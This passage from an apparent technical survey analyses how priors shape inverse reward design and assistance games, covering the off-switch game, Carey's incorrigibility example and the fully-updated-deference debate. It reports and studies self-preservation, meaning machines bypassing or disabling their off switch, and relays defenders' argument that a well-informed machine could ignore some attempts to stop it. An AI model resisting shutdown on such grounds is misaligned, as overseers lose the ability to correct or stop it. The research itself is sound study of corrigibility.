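The robot can't have worked out from Alice's proxy that lava is dangerous. Where the robot has a separate lava feature and no training map contains lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every proxy she could have written, so the lava weight drops out of both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z̃(w). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior, which makes this one of the cases in which data never overrule the prior. The inference is still useful because it narrows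 the weights on dirt and grass while leaving the lava weight as uncertain as before, so the robot can tell which of its estimates are unreliable. Whether it then avoids lava depends on the prior and on the planner.

Suppose a shortcut crosses one lava cell, and the detour around it carries a penalty of 0.4 for extra travel. The lava weight is relative to dirt, so 0 means "no worse than dirt". One builder thinks the weight may be −10, 0 or +1, while another thinks it is between 0 and 1. Both use the same proxy and the same maps, and both tell the robot to choose the route with the best worst case. The first builder's robot takes the detour because the worst case on the shortcut is −10. The second builder's robot drives across the lava because the worst case there is 0, and it avoids the 0.4 penalty. Both posteriors are correct given their priors, and the planners are equally cautious.

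The robot's behavior depends on its planner as well as the prior. Suppose the first builder assigns a probability of 1 percent to −10, 49 percent to 0 and 50 percent to +1. The mean weight is then 0.4, and a robot that plans on the mean takes the shortcut. A worst-case planner still takes the detour if −10 is on its list of possible weights, however unlikely that value is. In practice the list is a sample from the posterior, and a sample of 100 misses a 1 percent possibility about 37 percent of the time, so the choice of sample size affects safety.

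Bajgar and colleagues mention a middle course called CVaR, which averages over the worst part of the distribution. In this example, the robot takes the detour if it averages over less than the worst 25 percent, and the shortcut if it averages over more. Nothing Alice wrote helps determine which percentage is right.

An auditor would therefore want to see the prior first, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not state which one they used in Lavaland. Another 2017 reviewer complained that they did not address the prior and asked what to do about it, but conceded that there would be no universal answer. The versions with 50 raw numbers are harder still to audit, because the value of lava is the sum of 50 readings, each multiplied by its own weight. A prior on the weights implies something about how bad lava might be, but nobody could tell what without simulating it.

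### The zero point and other background assumptions

A worst-case planner needs a zero point from which to measure gains and losses. Suppose two candidate reward functions remain. Under one, turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 1. Under the other, left is worth 2 and right is worth 3. The worst case is 2 for left and 1 for right, so the robot turns left. If rewards are instead measured relative to turning right, left is worth 4 or −1 and right is worth 0 under both candidates, so the robot turns right. The difference in reward between the two turns hasn't changed under either candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features in this way leaves the posterior unchanged, so the problem comes entirely from the planner.

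"Inverse Reward Design" compares three zero points for measuring reward. Measuring from the robot's starting position makes it stay put when it is very unsure. Measuring from the average features in training makes it fall back on imitating its training behaviour. The third option compares each route with the total reward available on the map. The choice made a substantial difference, and the training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The paper predicts that the right choice will depend on the situation. This comparison came before the main experiment and used the two versions with direct terrain readings. The planner that performed best was kept, so the main results for those versions somewhat overstate how well the method works.

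In the same comparison, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. With a limited sample, one reward function may give lava a low reward and another may give something else a low reward, and the step-by-step rule can use both. However, the robot may then be guarding against a combination of wants that no single candidate contains, so an auditor may be unable to identify which possible Alice it was protecting.

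The method also needs an accurate record of the training environment. Suppose the robot's record includes a map Alice never tested, with lava across the shortest route, and her proxy gives lava a weight of zero. The proxy would send the robot through the lava on that map, so the robot would assume Alice had seen and approved this behaviour and conclude that she does not mind lava. An outsider can check whether the record is accurate by comparing it with the logs of what Alice ran.

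The model of the designer's mistakes would be harder to check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model carries implicit assumptions, for example that errors are independent, and they leave systematic bias and studies with human subjects to later work. Errors are not independent when a designer copies the weights from the last project and so makes the same mistake every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect the method to do badly unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward function. If terrain is coded as red, green and blue values, for instance, probably no linear reward function would fit.

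A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things, such as a giant pot of gold. In the shortcut example, the first builder's robot gives up a possible +1 each time it takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Asking the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed that idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the assistant picks the right flight from the training list, a nonstop one for $7. The assistant never picked an overnight flight in training, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one. Ordinary inverse reward design can conclude only that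 the $7 flight was the best on the list, so her preference about overnight flights remains uncertain.

Their method asks Alice to choose between a few reward functions, none of which has to be good. One question offers two reward functions that both ignore layovers, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that avoiding a night flight matters more to her than saving $2. The program selects the question expected to reveal the most about what she wants, allowing for noise in her answers. Offering only a few options also makes the constant Z̃, which is otherwise difficult to compute, easy to compute, because with five reward functions it is a sum of five terms.

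In simulations, asking as few as five small questions led to better choices in new environments than full inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Well-chosen questions led to still better choices. The simulated Alice followed the assumed human model exactly, with the same β of 0.5 that the program used, so these results don't show how well the method works when a person deviates from that model. The prior is at least explicit. It is uniform over a large sample of reward functions with weights between −9 and 9.

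None of this solves the lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues say that the method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Their program also plans using the posterior mean. Under a uniform prior from −9 to 9, the mean weight of an unseen feature stays at about zero, so the robot would treat lava as neutral. They suggest actively designing the training environments as well, which would mean putting some lava on a map and seeing how Alice responds.

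### One proxy for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same inference to make the designer's job easier. A designer who tunes one reward function for five environments often fixes one and breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then combine them:

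P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a grid world and 60 who tuned the movements of a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing a single reward function for all the environments together. It also led to 69.8 percent less regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in environments the participants had not seen. In the grid world, they also applied the inference to each person's single reward function. That lowered regret too, though separate design still did better. These results are evidence that treating a person's written reward as an observation can work better than taking it literally.

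However, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route and asked them for a reward function that would produce it. This gave the experimenters a known right answer, but it meant that participants were not expressing their own wishes. The studies therefore test whether people can turn a visible goal into numbers, not whether they can think of everything they want, which was Alice's difficulty.

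A written reward is weaker evidence when many different reward functions would lead to the right behaviour in that environment. In follow-up tests, Ratner and colleagues found that people finished such environments quickly but that regret was higher afterwards. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When each contained two or all five, it did about as well as joint design.

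Multiplying the terms together assumes that the proxies are independent given what the designer wants. If a designer consistently underestimates how much space a person's head needs, five proxies will contain the same mistake, and the posterior will concentrate further on that mistake with each one. Ratner and colleagues also plan on the posterior mean, so their planner does not make the robot cautious around unfamiliar things. The caution in Lavaland was a separate choice that the follow-up work mostly dropped.

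### Since 2025

Recent work on language models seems to cite inverse reward design more often than it uses it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) both cite it. The 2025 paper also assumes that every proxy reward is imperfect, but it responds by calibrating how the proxy is used to select a model's outputs, so that the proxy stays useful without being optimized too hard. An auditor could check that calibration setting but would find no stated belief about what people want.

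Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise Alice's situation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, someone who already knew the true reward function would learn nothing more from the proxy about the environment the machine will face. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable machine that maximises a fixed, outcome-based proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A worst-case planner may have the same problem, because if it scores whole routes and fixes its zero point in advance, the lowest value that any sampled reward function gives to a route is itself a fixed proxy.

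Language models now do some of Alice's work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains a robot policy on it in simulation, and revises the function using feedback. (This method is also abbreviated IRD, so a search for either one turns up the other.) On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

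Cases like these cast doubt on the starting assumption of inverse reward design, that the proxy produced good behaviour in training. Raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark score on simple manipulation (0.78) but only weakly on the assistance tasks (0.36), where success can depend on forces that a video does not show. If nobody measured the force, a robot that treats the final reward function as evidence would infer that its designer accepted a force of 3 kilonewtons. An auditor therefore needs to know which training environments the designer used and what the designer could observe in them.

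## Assistance games: a shared prior and the decision to defer

In inverse reward design, Alice writes a reward function and leaves the robot to plan with it. In an assistance game, she and the robot act in the same world, and the robot learns what she wants while they both work. The prior then also helps determine whether the robot will let her stop it.

### What both players have to know

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

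- a set of world states S
- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- an initial distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the reward parameter
- a discount factor γ for later rewards

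A draw from P₀ fixes the first state and θ. Only the person sees θ. At every step both see the state, choose an action, see what the other chose and receive the same reward. The machine therefore gets more reward only by serving the person's wants, and it doesn't adopt those wants as its own. If someone wants coffee every morning, the machine should learn to bring it rather than to want coffee for itself.

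P₀ serves as a prior that both players know. The person in an assistance game therefore knows what the machine initially assumes and can plan around it, whereas taxi drivers need not know the prior in a program that studies their routes. Using P₀ thus involves two assumptions about people. The first is about how wants vary among the people the machine may serve, which a survey could check. The second is that each of these people knows what the machine assumes about them, and this seems to get much less attention.

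The standard way to produce a shared prior in game theory is the Harsanyi transformation, in which Nature picks the unknown facts from a distribution that all players know. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses this transformation but also gives the robot its own subjective belief, which can be wrong.

In the main theorem of their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for one decision maker who cannot see the whole state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The machine then needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. But the best pair is what the person and the machine could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, and people rarely get to do that with a new machine.

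The machine's update depends on the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would have done under every possible θ. An example from the same paper illustrates this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items by hand, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes one paperclip and one staple. If the person ignores the machine, this is the best choice only when θ is exactly 0.5. If the person expects the machine to copy the pattern, it is the best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, because in that range 50 of each is worth more than 90 of either. The machine should therefore draw different conclusions from the same two items, depending on which policy the person follows.

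The example also shows what happens when the prior is not shared. Suppose the machine starts out 90 percent sure that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, and spreads the other 10 percent evenly from 0 to 1. A person with θ = 0.9 makes two paperclips, the strongest evidence they can give, and expects the machine to make 90 more. The machine infers that θ is above 0.5, but its mean estimate is only about 0.55, just too low for it to prefer 90 paperclips to 50 of each. It therefore makes 50 of each, and the person gets 50 units of value instead of 81.

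### Why an unsure machine leaves the switch alone

The best-known argument for assistance games concerns the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

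A person who never errs lets the action go ahead only when U is positive, so waiting for the person's decision is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. If the robot decides alone, it can expect only the larger of zero and the average of U, which is never more than the value of waiting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a positive and a negative U. This is the familiar result that free information never hurts a decision maker, where the information is the person's choice to allow the action or switch the robot off.

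The robot's model of the human matters as much as its uncertainty about U. If the robot assumes that whether it gets switched off does not depend on U, waiting is never better than the better of its other two options. A robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only if the person never makes a mistake.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth −2 on average, and deferring to a person who never errs is worth 6. Now suppose the machine's prior wrongly assigns probability 0.99 to the good outcome, and the person makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time.

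| Choice | True expected value | Value the machine computes with a prior of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who errs 5 percent of the time | 5.3 | 9.4 |

The machine acts because 9.7 is more than 9.4, and the person loses 2 on average instead of gaining 5.3. The machine's only mistake is its prior. If it also wrongly assumed that the person never errs, it would compare 9.7 with 9.9 and defer, and this second error would prevent the loss caused by the first.

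The prior does not have to be very accurate, though. If the person errs 5 percent of the time, the machine defers for any prior between about 0.10 and 0.97. It switches itself off below that range and acts above it. If the person errs 30 percent of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.82, and if the person chooses at random, the range vanishes. An auditor who knows the prior but not the assumed error rate can't tell whether a machine will defer.

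Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term rewards uncertainty and a person whose decisions follow U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if someone pressed the switch at random. An overconfident prior shrinks σ² and takes the first term with it. Their example is a car driving a toddler to preschool, where the right action is clear, the passenger's judgement is poor and the robot should not offer a big red button.

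A designer cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations with a bell-curve population of customers, customers got the most value on average when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The designer in this set-up gets the prior from something like market research, so an outsider could ask to see that research.

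*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person first sends a message about their preferences. When the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper ends with the question of whether designers could use knowledge of human utility to build priors that favour deferring. Such a prior might make a machine safer, but someone would have to record that it was built for caution, because a reader could otherwise mistake it for an estimate of what people want.

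### Orders, and a check for a wrong model

The off-switch game gives the person a single veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction, in which the person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence about θ and then takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

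If its model is right, a robot that plans on the posterior mean of the person's preferences never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. The worse the person's orders are, the more the first robot gains in the long run by overruling some of them, although bad orders are also weaker evidence and slow its learning. Milli and colleagues conclude that blind obedience reduces how much a robot can help.

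They then gave the robot wrong models, in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they should have but eventually reached the full advantage. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. It therefore seems safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

One of Milli and colleagues' results points to a disadvantage of starting from a prior. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and picks the reward weights that make the person's orders most probable. They prove that a wrong rationality parameter, β, doesn't change what this robot does. A wrong β can change what a robot that plans on the posterior mean does, because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh the prior. The maximum-likelihood robot also follows the person's first order whenever any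 other reward-inferring robot would, while a badly chosen prior can make the posterior-mean robot refuse a sensible first order.

That early obedience can be used to check for missing features. For example, a person might order the robot to take a 20-minute road when the other two roads take 10 and 30 minutes. If time is the robot's only feature, no weight on it makes the 20-minute road best, since people who like short trips would take the 10-minute road and people who like long ones would take the 30-minute road. The order makes sense only if the person also cares about something else, such as the view.

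In the check, the robot obeys every order for a trial period. It fits weights to each order separately and records whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. With a complete set of features, it nearly always should be. If this happens too rarely, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

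An outsider could run the same test on a log of orders, provided the log records the alternatives. The test cannot detect a missing feature that always occurs with one the robot has, as river views did with new surfaces in the two-city example, because every order will look reasonable. It also cannot detect a wrong prior, because the fitted weights don't depend on the prior.

### A sign error that learning cannot repair

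*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a case in which the machine ignores the off switch even though its prior over θ is correct. The fault is in the formula that turns θ into a reward. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky route is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, which is +2 or −50, and a safe route is worth 1 in both cases. The programmers entered the formula correctly in 90 percent of systems, but in the other 10 percent they made a sign error, so the machine computes 2 + 52θ.

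A faulty machine values the risky route at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it won't take the safe route whatever it learns about θ. In 5 percent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ = 1. The person loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9, and the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

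Carey then adds a switch that lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, partway along the risky route. The faulty machine still calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it continues, and the expected value stays negative. The person's order carries information about θ, but that information doesn't change this machine's decision.

It helps if the machine shuts down when told to, without consulting its beliefs. The person orders the safe route and orders a shutdown if the machine goes the other way. Working systems yield 1 and faulty ones yield 0, which gives 0.9 overall.

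Even this fails if the faulty machine can take a path that avoids the switch. Carey tries two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but it makes the working machines shut down as well, so the game is worth nothing. The second is a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what the machine would have earned by continuing. The person can then still stop the machine if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but if avoiding the switch slightly increases its reward, the machine will avoid it.

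Carey set the numbers so that the total comes out negative. If only 1 percent of systems had the sign error, the same loss would lower the total by only 0.25, and the game would be worth playing on average. The faulty machines would still ignore the switch, however rare they were. They fall outside the earlier theorems, which assume that the machine has the correct posterior. Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same problem. A system protected against some modelling errors can also remain incorrigible with respect to others, and Carey gives the trial-period check of Milli and colleagues as one example.

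Carey wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module. This would also make an audit easier, because an examiner can test a stop command by giving it under many conditions. The incentive to defer, by contrast, depends on the whole prior, the reward formula and the human model all being close to right.

### A machine that has finished learning

The off-switch argument works only if the person's decision gives the machine information it cannot get more easily elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, has developed this into a general objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance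 Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and relays a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

In the blog's example, a machine has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and the programmer reaches for the off switch, which is strong evidence against that theory. Letting the programmer switch it off now looks better than guessing between the other two, because people will then pursue what they want, which should overlap with whichever theory is right. But the machine calculates that the best plan is to keep the switch out of reach, find out which theory is right, and act on it. If people want none of the three, they get something they don't want and can no longer stop the machine.

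In the earlier example, even a small human error rate can give the machine a reason to bypass the person. With the correct prior of 0.6, deferring to a person who never errs is worth 6. Finding out the value of the action independently is also worth 6, minus any utility the inquiry uses up, so the machine has no reason to bypass the person. If the person errs 5 percent of the time, deferring is worth 5.3, and the machine does better to find out for itself whenever the inquiry uses up less than 0.7. The person is also better off if what the machine finds out is true. The danger is that the machine finishes learning and is wrong, which can happen when its prior leaves out the true reward function.

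One of Russell's objections was to the complaint that assistance games only push the problem up a level, since somebody still has to write correct rules for inferring preferences. He compared writing those rules to writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct, instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than human preferences, but answered that this does not help with shutdown. If the rule leads to the wrong reward function, he argued, "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down."

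Russell also maintained that the machine would, in the end, let people switch it off. His view assumes a machine that begins with a weak prior and converges gradually, so that it has something to learn from the person for a long time. That seems right while the machine is still learning. How reassuring it is afterwards depends on whether the prior was broad enough to converge on what people want, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to write such a prior.

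Some defenders of assistance games accept that a fully updated machine would resist being switched off, and they don't see this as a problem. If the machine really knew what people wanted, they argue, it should ignore some attempts to stop it, just as a self-driving car should ignore a toddler who tries to switch it off. Designers also can't easily keep the machine uncertain forever. If no evidence could settle what people want, a person reaching for the switch couldn't settle it either, and the machine would again treat being switched off as an accident unrelated to human preferences.

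A robot can still have a reason to defer after it has learned the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot with the exact reward function may still lack some fact about the world that the person knows, and may be heading for disaster as a result. This reason to defer lasts as long as people know relevant things that the robot doesn't, which may not be long if the robot is much better informed than its users.

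The two sides disagree more about whether anyone could get the prior right than about the mathematics. To judge how long a machine will keep deferring, an auditor would need to know its prior and what else it can learn from.

### A prior made of houses

Until recently, these arguments concerned very small games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so no program could list them and update the probability of each.

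AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead. Searching ahead requires predicting what will happen next and how valuable it will be, and both depend here on a goal the assistant can't see. The assistant therefore plans using a neural network that predicts the person's next action and, for each position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.

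This prior comes from a collection of houses rather than a formula. Participants in an earlier study built any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down the ones that were somewhat too big for their grid. An auditor can inspect such a collection more easily than a bell curve over unlabelled features. The houses used to test the assistant were not in its training data, but they came from the same collection. The results therefore show that the assistant can cope with new houses of a familiar kind, but not what it would do for someone who wanted a different structure, such as a bridge.

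Laidlaw and colleagues tested the human model more thoroughly. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared eight human models with the recordings. The table shows four of these models. Prediction error measures how improbable people's actions in the solo sessions are under a model, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
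|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with AlphaZero's search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model closest to Boltzmann rationality was by far the worst predictor of human behaviour, and it built far faster than people do. Assistants trained with either of the two reward-seeking models also did worst when paired with other human models. The sample was only five people, but the study directly compared the field's standard human model with human behaviour.

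Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combines imitation and search. None of these models requires the player to know what the assistant assumes, so the game no longer has a shared prior. The prior describes only the assistant's expectations, and recordings of people replace the theory of how an informed partner would behave.

In simulation, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the human model's actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen people then each built a house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and the expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections.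 When it had made the walls too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. However, the game has no off switch, so these results are not evidence that the assistant would let someone stop it.

Laidlaw and colleagues had to drop the shared reward to get a rival method to work at all. They rewarded that assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that such a reward could encourage it to prevent the person from acting.

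They also sketch a version for language models. A large set of written task descriptions would replace the houses, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. The prior would then consist of the tasks someone chose for the set, and an auditor could read them.

### Two results from July 2026

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use no prior over preferences. The person's preference may change every round, in any sequence fixed before play begins, and the assistant assumes nothing about which preferences are common. They measure success by regret, here the gap between what the person and assistant earned together and a fraction, 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent), of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than about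 T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players agree beforehand on how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the rate improves to about the square root of T. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Without a prior, the method relies on other assumptions about people. The assistant must see the reward after every round, which is a strong assumption because the other methods exist precisely because nobody can observe how much a person values an outcome. The person must follow a prescribed learning algorithm. The person's preferences must also not react to what the assistant does, since Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits when they do. An auditor could ask whether users report their satisfaction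 after every round and whether the assistant is changing their preferences.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) keep the shared prior and look for games in which it hardly matters. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. They can make a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. The person moves first and places a block at the side.

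A robot that expects the person to ignore it treats this move as the only good one for the wide shape and one of two equally good ones for the tall shape. If its prior for "wide" was b, its posterior is at most 2b/(1 + b), no matter how rational it assumes the person is. With b = 0.2, the posterior is at most 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. For any prior below one third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, even though its beliefs are correct given its human model.

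Their alternative is a robot that expects the person to choose moves with the robot's reaction in mind. A person who wants the tall shape would do better to place a block on top, because only the tall shape allows that move and the robot would then be certain. The robot can therefore infer that a block at the side means "wide". Starting from any prior strictly between 0 and 1, the robot becomes sure after one move, and the person can get either shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works, and is optimal, whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling does not leave the person worse off. The proof takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. With a less reliable person and a prior of 0.01, the robot may stay unsure.

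They checked the result by computation on the block example, without human participants, so nobody has tested either the prior or the assumption that people signal in this way. The robot's success now depends on that assumption, as it used to depend on the prior. Suppose 20 percent of people want the wide shape, and the rest want the tall one and pick either good move at random, without thinking about signals. The new robot then builds the wrong shape for half of those who want the tall one and is right 60 percent of the time overall. The robot that expected people to ignore it builds the tall shape for everybody and is right 80 percent of the time.

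## When the true preferences lie outside the stated possibilities

The block-stacking robot could guess the wrong shape, but both shapes were on its list. What a person wants may not be on the list. If the true reward function is missing, evidence can't raise its probability, and Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed candidates, which are all false.

A machine might record which drink a person takes at the office each morning and consider only two hypotheses, "likes coffee" and "likes tea". Under each hypothesis, the preferred drink is worth 1 and the other 0. β is 2, and the prior is even. In fact, the person doesn't care whether the drink is coffee or tea and takes whichever is hot. Only one is hot each morning, and on 70 percent of days it is the coffee.

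### The least bad hypothesis wins

The machine predicts coffee on 88 percent of days under "likes coffee" and on 12 percent under "likes tea". Each coffee day therefore adds 2 to the log-odds for "likes coffee", and each tea day subtracts 2. With coffee on 70 percent of days, the average gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8 a day. After ten typical days the log-odds are 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis. If the designer had set a prior of only 0.001 for "likes coffee", reaching those odds would have taken about nine more days.

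Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis predicts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where p(x) is how often outcome x really happens and q(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A perfect hypothesis scores zero. Here "likes coffee" scores 0.116 and "likes tea" scores 0.916, and the difference of 0.8 is the daily gain in log-odds.

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Robert Berk with the first study of how a posterior behaves as data accumulate when the model is wrong. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence from the true distribution. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger hypothesis spaces. The result needs conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration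 in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement on the prior is not enough. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, also showed that the posterior need not settle on a fixed distribution over the closest hypotheses.

Divergence only measures how good the predictions are in the setting where the data was collected. If the machine orders coffee every morning in that setting, the person gets a hot drink on 70 percent of days, which is tolerable. But if the person moves to an office where tea is the hot drink on 90 percent of days, the same machine brings them a cold drink nine days out of ten.

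The false hypothesis that the machine settles on also depends on which other hypotheses the designer includes. Suppose the designer adds "does not care", under which the person picks at random. Its divergence is 0.082, lower than that of "likes coffee", so in the long run the machine will assign nearly all its probability to "does not care". This is arguably closer to the truth about coffee and tea, but it does not help the machine get the person a hot drink.

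### Certainty can come before reliability

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) examines why Bayesian software gives evolutionary trees suspiciously high probabilities. In its simplest example, the data come from a fair coin, and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40 percent or 60 percent of the time. Both are equally wrong, and the data contain no information for or against either. Yet after 1,000 tosses, one hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99 percent in about 73 percent of data sets. After a million tosses, this happens in more than 99 percent of data sets, and which hypothesis it is depends on chance.

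When one hypothesis is slightly better, it eventually gets nearly all the probability. Yang and Zhu changed the 40 percent to 42 percent and found that after 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still had more than 99 percent of the probability in 14.8 percent of data sets. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports the same tendency in published macroeconomics and neuroscience studies, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large differences.

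The office machine with three equally likely candidates has this problem. After a hundred days, about 45 percent of the time it assigns more than 99 percent probability to "does not care", and about 22 percent of the time it assigns that much to "likes coffee". An auditor who looked only at the posterior could not tell these cases from ones where the machine had identified the true preferences.

### How a fitted β hides the error

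The two-candidate machine predicts coffee on 88 percent of days, but the person takes it on 70 percent. This error takes time to detect. Under "likes coffee", the probability of seven or fewer coffees in ten days is about 11 percent, so a sensible observer would not be alarmed by that result, although the odds for this false hypothesis have already reached 3,000 to 1. After fifty days, the probability of 35 or fewer coffees is about 1 in 2,000, and the model's error is obvious.

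A designer who sees the mismatch may decide that people are less reliable than β = 2 implies and fit β to the data, which lowers it to about 0.85. The machine now predicts coffee on 70 percent of days, exactly as observed. Its odds for "likes coffee" grow more slowly but still reach 3,000 to 1 after about 24 days. The model now treats the 30 percent of days with tea as mistakes by someone who likes coffee, and no check on the overall frequencies will find anything wrong.

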